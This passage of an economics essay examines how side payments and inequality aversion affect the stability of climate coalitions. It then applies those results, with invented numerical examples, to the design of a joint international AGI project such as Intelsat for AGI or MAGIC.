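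### Is it fair to pay for the option of leaving?

Optimal transfers raise the same problem, since they depend on what a country could get by leaving, not on what it needs or has contributed. In the four-player example, A receives the most although it contributes the least on average. In the coalitions tested with WITCH, the payments needed for stability seem to run mostly from poorer regions to richer ones. A country can thus receive more because it is well placed to free-ride, which many people would consider the opposite of merit.

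The main defence of optimal transfers is that a fairer division does not help poor countries if it makes others leave and the coalition collapses. In STACO-3's best coalition, each of the five regions that receive money, including China and India, gets more than twice what it would get without an agreement. Under the conventional fairness formulas, only small coalitions that achieve little are stable.

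Defenders can also point out that members may divide the surplus by any standard of fairness they like. This argument is weak when the surplus is as small as in the STACO-3 coalition, where nearly all the money goes to matching what each member would get by leaving.

Both arguments also assume that countries care only about their own payoff. If a government would rather leave than accept an unfair division, giving it as much as it would get outside is not enough to keep it in the coalition.

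### Transfers for players who dislike inequality

Rogna and Vogt (2025), in *Coalition Formation with Cooperation-Enhancing Transfers When Players Are Heterogeneous and Inequality-Averse*, designed a transfer scheme for such players. They use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain why people in experiments reject low offers and give money away. With n players, player i's utility is

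πᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ(πⱼ − πᵢ) − β/(n − 1) × Σ(πᵢ − πₖ),

where π is a player's payoff. The first sum runs over all players who are better off than i, and the second over all who are worse off. The parameter α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Rogna and Vogt take their main values, 0.833 and 0.288, from Fehr and Schmidt's experimental results.

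Like the almost ideal sharing scheme, their scheme gives every member its outside payoff plus a share of the coalition surplus. The shares maximise the members' total utility, as long as no member ends up with lower utility than in the coalition without transfers. In practice, the whole surplus often goes to the poorest member, because giving part of it to a member in the middle would make poorer members feel further behind.

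Rogna and Vogt tested the scheme in a simple abatement game with 12 regions, using data from the RICE model. They compared it with six other ways of dividing the surplus, all of which also guarantee each member at least what it would get outside the coalition. When regions are averse to inequality, the way members divide the surplus affects which coalitions are stable, which is not the case in the standard model. The table shows how many coalitions are internally stable with 2015 data.

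| Division of the surplus | Internally stable coalitions |
|---|---|
| Rogna and Vogt's scheme | 137 |
| Inverse of GDP per head | 100 |
| Equal shares | 66 |
| Inverse of emissions | 55 |
| Population | 48 |
| Emissions | 36 |
| GDP | 35 |
| No transfers | 11 |

Rules that favour poor regions do well here, although formulas based on poverty did badly in STACO-1, because Rogna and Vogt first give each member what it would get outside the coalition and redistribute only what is left.

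The improvement is still modest. With the main values of α and β, the largest coalition that is both internally and externally stable has four of the 12 regions. The best stable coalition, made up of the United States, China, India and Africa, provides 18% of the highest attainable abatement. No coalition under the other six rules provides more than about 5%.

Larger coalitions become stable when players dislike being behind more strongly, but only up to a point. The next table shows this for 2015 data and a β of 0.288.

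| α | Stable coalitions | Members in the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 11 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 |
| 3 | 104 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |

Rogna and Vogt think this pattern probably arises because α affects how many coalitions have a surplus to share. They also concede that values of α above 2 may be unlikely, so the coalitions of nine should be given little weight.

One of these coalitions would require very unusual preferences. Europe pays all the money and Africa receives 97% of it. In money terms, the eight members other than Africa would do at least as well by leaving. They stay only because they dislike being so much richer than Africa. If β falls from 0.288 to 0.05, the largest stable coalition shrinks from nine members to six.

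The model also treats each region as one person with an average income, so the payments balance per head. But the regions that receive money have far more people than Europe, so Europe's total payment would not cover what they are supposed to receive.

It is also unclear whether governments have such preferences. Rogna and Vogt argue that negotiators answer to voters who have them, and they cite an experiment suggesting that inequality aversion may influence climate negotiators. But the values of α and β come from laboratory experiments on individuals, and no comparable estimates exist for countries.

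### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments show how people behave when real money is at stake, though the sums are small and the players are usually students. McGinty, Milam and Gelves (2012), in *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision*, tested an optimal allocation rule in a laboratory game. Such a rule can work only if people will join a coalition that leaves free-riders better off and accept a division based on what each could get elsewhere. Other experiments have examined these two conditions separately.

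In *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) put students into groups of ten and had each student decide whether to join a coalition. If enough joined to make the coalition profitable, all members automatically contributed to a public good. Otherwise nobody contributed and everyone earned 8 experimental dollars (80 US cents). Players could see how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided.

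The experiment had four versions, each with 52 trials. The table shows the earnings when a coalition had just enough members.

| Members needed | Earnings of a member | Earnings of an outsider | Coalitions formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 17 | 96% |
| 3 | 11 | 26 | 75% |
| 6 | 10 | 17 | 87% |
| 6 | 11 | 26 | 62% |

If players cared only about their own earnings, a coalition would form every time, because once so many have refused that everyone left is needed, each remaining player earns more by joining than by letting the coalition fail. But coalitions failed more often in versions of the game where outsiders earned much more than members, even though members also earned slightly more in those versions. McEvoy and Stranlund conclude that some players would rather give up money than let others profit from their work.

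Both comparisons between small and large earnings gaps set students from one university against students from another. But the first university had the small gap in one comparison and the large gap in the other, so a difference between the two student groups is unlikely to explain both results.

McEvoy and Stranlund also expected coalitions to form more often when they needed six members rather than three, since fewer players could free-ride. The results did not support this, perhaps because six people are harder to coordinate.

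The experiment had no transfers, but its results are relevant to them. If a player left a coalition of the minimum size, the coalition would collapse and the player would earn only 8, so every member earned more than its outside payoff. Such a coalition is internally stable by the standard test, yet up to 38% of groups failed to form one. Optimal transfers that give members barely more than their outside payoff may likewise fail to produce a coalition, especially if outsiders visibly do much better, as Japan does in STACO-3's best coalition.

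The obligation to act for the group may also discourage people from joining. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, an experiment comparing several sets of rules, found that few players formed a coalition when members had to take full account of the benefits to one another, as the standard test assumes they do.

In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let three players negotiate freely over which coalition to form and how to share its earnings. Players with more bargaining power earned more, but only when a smaller coalition that excluded one of the weaker players was a credible threat. Even then, the players divided the money much more equally than predicted by the nucleolus, a conventional solution from game theory.

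People thus seem to accept that someone with a strong alternative should get a larger share, but not as large a share as theory suggests. This is a problem for optimal transfers, which have little room for compromise when the surplus is small. In STACO-3's best coalition, moving even 1% of the joint payoff towards equality would give at least one member less than it could get by leaving. The bargaining experiment tests this only indirectly, because its players gained power from the threat to exclude someone, whereas countries in a climate agreement gain it from being able to free-ride.

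### Payments in practice

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, is the best-known case of transfers helping to bring countries into an environmental treaty. The fund pays developing countries for the extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. According to Rogna and Vogt, this essentially freed low-income members from any abatement costs.

In 1990, the treaty's members set the fund's budget at $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. They most wanted China, which joined in 1991, and India, which joined in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join besides the money.

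Rogna and Vogt doubt that the fund can serve as a model for climate agreements. Protecting the ozone layer offered a better ratio of benefits to costs than climate action does, and rich countries would have to raise far larger sums to move the world economy away from fossil fuels. Dutta and Mateen report that the Green Climate Fund had received only $9.3 billion by October 2023. The 2022 UN climate conference had estimated that a low-carbon economy would require at least $4–6 trillion of investment a year.

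Payments also do not guarantee lower emissions. Gavard and Schoch (2021), in *Climate Finance and Emission Reductions*, examined about 20 years of data from countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. They found that public money for cutting emissions tended to increase them, possibly because it paid for construction and stimulated the economy. The effect was small, since an extra $1,000 per tonne of a country's emissions, an enormous sum, raised them by about 1%. Private investment had no significant effect for five years, then reduced emissions in the sixth.

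## A joint AGI project: what the transfer results imply

Like the members of a climate treaty, each member of a joint AGI project would compare what it gets by staying with what it could get by leaving. The result could differ, however, because outsiders to a climate coalition get cleaner air for free, whereas outsiders to an AGI project might share in its discoveries or might fall behind its members in wealth and power.

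### What the proposals offer members and outsiders

One model for such a project is Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how it worked. Members invested capital and paid for the satellite time they used, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Voting shares were based on expected use, which initially gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from members holding another 12.5%.

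Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI under the name "Intelsat for AGI". It includes a draft treaty, although Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Non-members that also stopped such training would be "in good standing" and receive some of the benefits.

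*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a more exclusive project. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other AI training above a set amount of computing power.

| | Intelsat (1964) | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, European countries, Canada, Japan, Australia; others could join later | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others, including China, may buy in | Any country |
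| Division of benefits | Returns in proportion to investment | Profits by equity: United States 52%, other founders 15%, later buyers 23%, countries in good standing 10% | "Equitably" among members, with no formula |
| Outsiders | Could build rival systems, but the Soviet one stayed small | In good standing: a share of profits, access to some models, trade in AI products. Others: no AI-related trade | Export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them |

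A narrower idea is a partnership between the US government, American companies and allied states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists two main drawbacks for the United States: it would have to share decisions, access and benefits, and secrets would be harder to protect.

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a joint AGI project. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative in October 2026 to speed up science with AI and give researchers more access to advanced computing. The countries agreed to cooperate on using AI, but the initiative does not require them to build AGI together.

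### The closest formal models

No published model appears to apply the climate economists' test, with outside payoffs and side payments among several countries, to a joint AGI project, though some models of AI races cover parts of the problem.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, the firm earns profits at the rate

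e^(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β and both are positive. A rival's progress therefore lowers a firm's profit. But if the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the limit of what is safe. They can race at a speed of 1 or keep pace with safety research, which advances at a slower speed g. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Keeping pace is at least as good for both of them if

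λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is in the model. Even then, the firms may still race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so each firm races if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows any number of players, and any two of them can agree to share intellectual property and the gains from joint work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models whether countries would join an agreement to restrain AI development and comply with it, given assumed national payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model with two blocs, in which the most stable agreement is the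 one that least improves a bloc's chance of winning the race if it breaks the agreement first. This is close to the climate economists' focus on outside payoffs, except that the remedy is to make leaving less rewarding rather than to pay members to stay.

### Research ventures that help or hurt outsiders

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that do research together. The results depend on spillovers, the benefits that outsiders get from the joint research, for example by copying it.

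A research venture with large spillovers resembles a climate coalition. *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1995) found that firms usually form a venture smaller than the best one, which would include them all. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) found that a venture of all firms is rarely an equilibrium when spillovers are high, whether or not members can refuse newcomers. Government subsidies could help, just as outside money could help a climate coalition.

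*Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) models firms that lower one another's costs by pooling their knowledge or equipment in a joint venture. Without spillovers, the venture hurts outsiders because its members can produce more cheaply. All firms end up in the venture if anyone may join, but members who can refuse newcomers often do, because a newcomer gains access to everything the members have pooled and brings only its own contribution.

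An example with eight firms shows why a newcomer may be unable to buy its way in. In the simplest version of Yi's model, a firm in a venture of n members earns a profit proportional to

[A + (N + 1)n − Σnⱼ²]²,

where N is the number of firms, A measures how large the market is relative to costs, and the sum adds up the squared sizes of all ventures, counting a lone firm as a venture of one. The table uses N = 8 and A = 60.

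| | Seven members, one outsider | All eight are members |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each member | 5,329 | 4,624 |
| Profit of the outsider | 361 | – |
| Total profit | 37,664 | 36,992 |

The eighth firm would gain 4,263 by joining, but the other seven would lose 705 each, or 4,935 together. Even if the eighth firm gave them its entire gain, they would be better off without it. Consumers would gain 7,518 from lower prices, so keeping the firm out is bad for society. Side payments among the firms cannot solve this, because the consumers who benefit are not part of the bargain.

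In this example, enlarging the venture violates superadditivity because the members and the newcomer earn less together than they did apart. Eyckmans and Finus explain that such firms cooperate on research but still compete for customers. Competition among the members grows with the venture and can cancel the benefit of cheaper production. Members of a joint AGI project could have the same problem if they used its technology to compete with one another in trade or military power.

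Several rival ventures may also form. Greenlee (2005), in *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures*, studies firms that share research but do not maximise their joint profits. When ventures can limit their membership, the model predicts at most three ventures over much of the range of spillovers. For AGI, this would mean rival blocs, which the standard climate test leaves out because it allows only one coalition.

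### Would outsiders to an AGI project gain or lose?

An AGI project could affect outsiders in both ways at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a useful formula for the loser of a race to deploy AGI. Its payoff is

SπV − (1 − π)D,

where V is the economic value of AGI, S is the loser's share of that value, π is the probability that the AGI does what its developers intend, and D is the damage to each side if it does not. The formula can also describe a country outside a joint project.

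With invented values of 100 for V and 200 for D, an outsider's payoff is 18 − 20 = −2 if a small project has a 90% chance of success and leaves an outsider 20% of the market. If a larger project raises the chance of success to 95%, the outsider's payoff rises to 9 if it keeps its 20% share, but drops to −5.25 if its share falls to 5%. The outsider gains from the larger project only if it keeps more than about 8.4% of the market.

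A larger project may not be safer, either. Forethought's plan would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but argues that a project far enough ahead of its competitors could pause at dangerous moments. Outsiders could be worse off if the project made AGI arrive sooner without giving extra time for safety.

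The current AI market suggests large spillovers. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best are only some months behind the best closed ones. US export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as highly inventive despite having far less computing power.

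A lag of several months can still matter. Suppose costs fall tenfold a year and an outsider's costs follow the same path as the leader's, but six months later. At any given time, the outsider then pays about 3.2 times as much for the same result. Falling costs soon let outsiders afford what the leaders could do earlier, but outsiders may still not share in an advantage that depends on being first.

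The current market is also a poor guide to a project that restricts access. Both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would ban large training runs outside the project and control the supply of chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for slowing the development of superintelligence, would instead make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

Members of an AGI project can choose much of how the project affects outsiders, whereas members of a climate coalition cannot keep cleaner air from outsiders. Under MAGIC, outsiders would probably lose economically and militarily, though they might gain from lower risk. Under Intelsat for AGI, the effect on a country would depend on whether it is in good standing. With fully public research, outsiders would benefit in much the same way as they do from a climate coalition.

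### An example with three powers

In an invented example, the players are a leader L, its rival R, and a group of middle powers M that acts as one player. Without an agreement they get 40, 25 and 10, a total of 75. If two of them form a project, their combined payoff is 72 for L and R, 56 for L and M, and 40 for R and M.

The next table shows each player's payoff if it stays outside while the other two cooperate. These are the members' outside payoffs for a project of all three.

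| | No agreement | Outside, if outsiders gain | Outside, if outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40 | 46 | 36 |
| R | 25 | 30 | 18 |
| M | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 75 | 96 | 60 |

**Outsiders gain.** Suppose all three together earn 95. Their outside payoffs add up to 96, so no side payments among them can keep all three in. Each pair is stable, because it earns more than its members would get alone and the third player would lose by joining. The best pair is L and R, which brings the three players' total to 92, including M's 20, and closes 85% of the gap between no agreement and full cooperation. The other two pairs close 55% each.

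If L and R share their surplus equally, they get 43.5 and 28.5. M contributes nothing and gets 20, twice what it would get without an agreement. In a climate treaty, the shortfall of 1 would have to come from outside money. In an AGI project, L and R could also keep some of their research secret. If this lowered M's outside payoff from 20 to 18, the three outside payoffs would add up to 94, and side payments could keep all three in the project.

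**Outsiders lose.** If all three together still earn 95 but their outside payoffs add up to only 60, the surplus is 35 and the full project is the only stable coalition. With equal shares of the surplus, L gets 47⅔, R gets 29⅔ and M gets 17⅔, so each does better than without an agreement.

L and R might still leave together and earn 72 as a pair. To prevent this, the project has to give them a combined total of at least 72, so M can receive at most 23. Equal shares of the surplus meet this condition and also give the other two pairs enough to stay.

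Partial projects are much less attractive in this version. If L and M cooperate without R, they gain 6 and R loses 7, so the total for all three falls from 75 to 74. This pair resembles the founding group of Intelsat for AGI, which includes the United States and its allies but not China. This suggests that bringing China in later could matter more than the founding agreement. With different numbers, however, the pair could raise the total.

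**Outsiders lose, but the full project earns little.** Now suppose all three together earn only 76, perhaps because decisions are slower, secrets leak or members compete with each other. The outside payoffs still add up to 60, so the surplus is 16 and no member would leave on its own. M also wants to join L and R, since it gets only 6 outside.

But L and R prefer to keep M out. M needs at least 6, which leaves at most 70 for L and R, who already have 72. As in the example with eight firms, the newcomer cannot pay enough to be admitted. L and R would accept M only if the full project earned at least 78.

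If anyone may join, M enters anyway. If the three players split the surplus equally, L gets 41⅓, R gets 23⅓ and M gets 11⅓. R is worse off than with no agreement, but it stays because it would get only 18 by leaving. The total for all three players falls from 78 to 76. Open membership is therefore worse for society here, although it is better in Yi's model. The right entry rule depends on what the newcomer adds and on who else benefits.

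The numbers are invented, but the result of the second version follows from Weikard's theorem on negative externalities. The theorem does not cover the third version, because adding M lowers the joint payoff.

### What carries over from the climate results

Before negotiating shares, governments should compare what the full project would earn with the sum of what its members could get by leaving. If the total is too small, as in the first version of the example, no formula for dividing it can keep every member in. If members can refuse newcomers, governments should also check what smaller groups would earn. In the third version, the full project earns 16 more than that sum, yet L and R would still exclude M.

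Payments should then cover outside payoffs first. A simple formula such as equal shares can fail even when there is a large surplus. Here the surplus is 35, but if the three players divide 95 equally, each gets 31⅔, and L leaves because it can get 36 outside. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what an equitable division would be.

The equity shares in Intelsat for AGI do better. Suppose these shares divide the entire joint payoff of 95, and R buys all the equity on offer to later members. L's 52% is then worth 49.4, R's 23% is worth 21.85, and the other founders' 15% is worth 14.25. When outsiders lose, all three players get more than they would by leaving, even without the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. R's 21.85 is still below the 25 it would get without an agreement, and R would also have to pay for its equity.

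When outsiders gain from the project, the same shares give R and M less than they could get outside it. No other division of the 95 would give every member as much as it could get by leaving. The formula therefore works only if the project hurts those who leave. Forethought's proposal would do this by cutting uncooperative countries off from AI-related trade.

Benefits for outsiders in good standing make leaving more attractive. Suppose the project compensates any outsider for its losses, so that L, R and M would get 40, 25 and 10 by leaving. The surplus of the full project then falls from 35 to 20 when it earns 95, and from 16 to 1 when it earns 76. Compensation also gives outsiders less reason to steal the project's technology or start a race. A project that creates large gains can provide it and still have enough surplus to keep its members, but one with small gains may not.

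Applying the finding that transfers work best when one or two countries have most of the stake to AGI requires more caution. The United States may dominate AI development, but it does not necessarily value a joint project most. A leader that could succeed alone may have less reason to pay for cooperation than a country that fears being left behind.

### Where an AGI project may differ

**Nobody knows the payoffs for AGI.** Climate economists at least have estimates of each region's costs and damages. For AGI, governments would have to guess who would win a race and what winning would be worth, and each might be too optimistic about its own chances.

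Suppose two countries can either race for a prize worth 100, which the winner keeps, or cooperate and share it. If one believes it has a 70% chance of winning and the other believes it has a 50% chance, they expect 70 and 50 from racing. These add up to 120, so no division of 100 gives both countries as much as they expect from racing. If they also agree that racing risks a disaster that would leave both with nothing, each expects less from racing, and an agreement becomes possible once they put that risk at one in six or more. If disaster would leave them worse off than having nothing, a smaller risk would be enough.

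**Members can take knowledge with them.** In the standard climate test, a country that leaves a coalition gets the same payoff as if it had never joined. A country that leaves an AGI project may keep what its scientists have learned, or even a copy of the model. Suppose, in the version where outsiders lose and the total is 95, that this knowledge adds 12 to what each member could get by leaving. The outside payoffs then add up to 96, which is more than the total, so the full project is no longer stable.

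Forethought's plan tries to limit this risk by encrypting the model and giving each founding member only part of it. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. All founders would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. These measures are aimed mainly at the United States, which would host half of the computing power and could otherwise take over the project once it succeeded.

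**Power is harder to share than money.** If L minds R's gains, L loses more from a payment than the amount it hands over. For example, if L loses half a unit of value for every unit R gains, paying R 10 units leaves L 15 units worse off. The coalition surplus then overstates what side payments can achieve.

Friedman makes a similar criticism of the AI Futures Project's scenario in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Giving China access to research and time to catch up could persuade it to join, but could also make the agreement unacceptable to the United States. Keeping a large American lead could make the agreement unacceptable to China.

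Countries can trade votes, the location of data centres and access to models as well as money, which can help when members value these things differently. But giving one member more votes reduces another's influence, and members may disagree about what the AI should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that if two nations cannot agree on a policy for a jointly owned AI system, each may prefer to build its own.

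**An AGI project may have no later round of negotiation.** In STACO, renegotiation can support a larger first coalition because the other regions have decades in which to punish one that leaves. A country that leaves an AGI project shortly before it succeeds, and then finishes the work alone, might become too powerful for the others to punish. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, but its model does not include them.

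Renegotiation can also make the leader reluctant to join. Intelsat's founders agreed quickly because the first terms were temporary and favoured the United States. Under the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, the United States had at most 40% of the votes, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role. Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI would adopt permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, bargaining power could have shifted sharply towards whoever controls the technology, so weaker members would have good reason to settle the most important terms at the start.

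### Objections and replies

*The leader could build AGI alone.* The United States could also have built a satellite network alone, since it had the technology and the American company created for the purpose had raised $200 million from investors. It still chose an international project, mainly to win influence during the Cold War. Forethought argues that the United States would depend more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, because some of them supply essential equipment for making chips. In the three-power example, L also gains from cooperating, since it gets 47⅔ in the full project and 40 alone. But that gain is an assumption, and a government that expected to win safely by itself would have little reason to share control.

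Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that shared danger is enough to make countries cooperate without payments only when the risk is high. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A proposal in Lawfare for a joint US-Chinese laboratory raises a similar problem, that the leader could share its best model at almost no cost but could also secretly keep a better one. A joint laboratory would help only if it stayed ahead of any secret national project.

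Paying countries according to what they could get by leaving rewards them for making threats. This problem is more serious for AGI than for climate agreements, because governments can deliberately improve their position outside an AGI project. Forethought suggests that US allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to build a rival AI programme to persuade the United States to accept a joint project.

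In the version of the example with a surplus of 35, suppose R spends 5 on a national programme that raises its outside payoff from 18 to 28. With equal shares of the surplus, its payoff in the project rises from 29⅔ to 36⅓, so it gains 1⅔ after paying for the programme. L and M lose 3⅓ each. If all three do the same, the gains and losses in their project payoffs cancel out, and each is worse off by the 5 it spent.

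The project could reduce this incentive by basing payments on each country's position at a fixed date before negotiations began. But R would leave if its real outside payoff later rose above its payment. A verified ban on large training runs outside the project addresses the cause more directly, because it stops members from building up an alternative.
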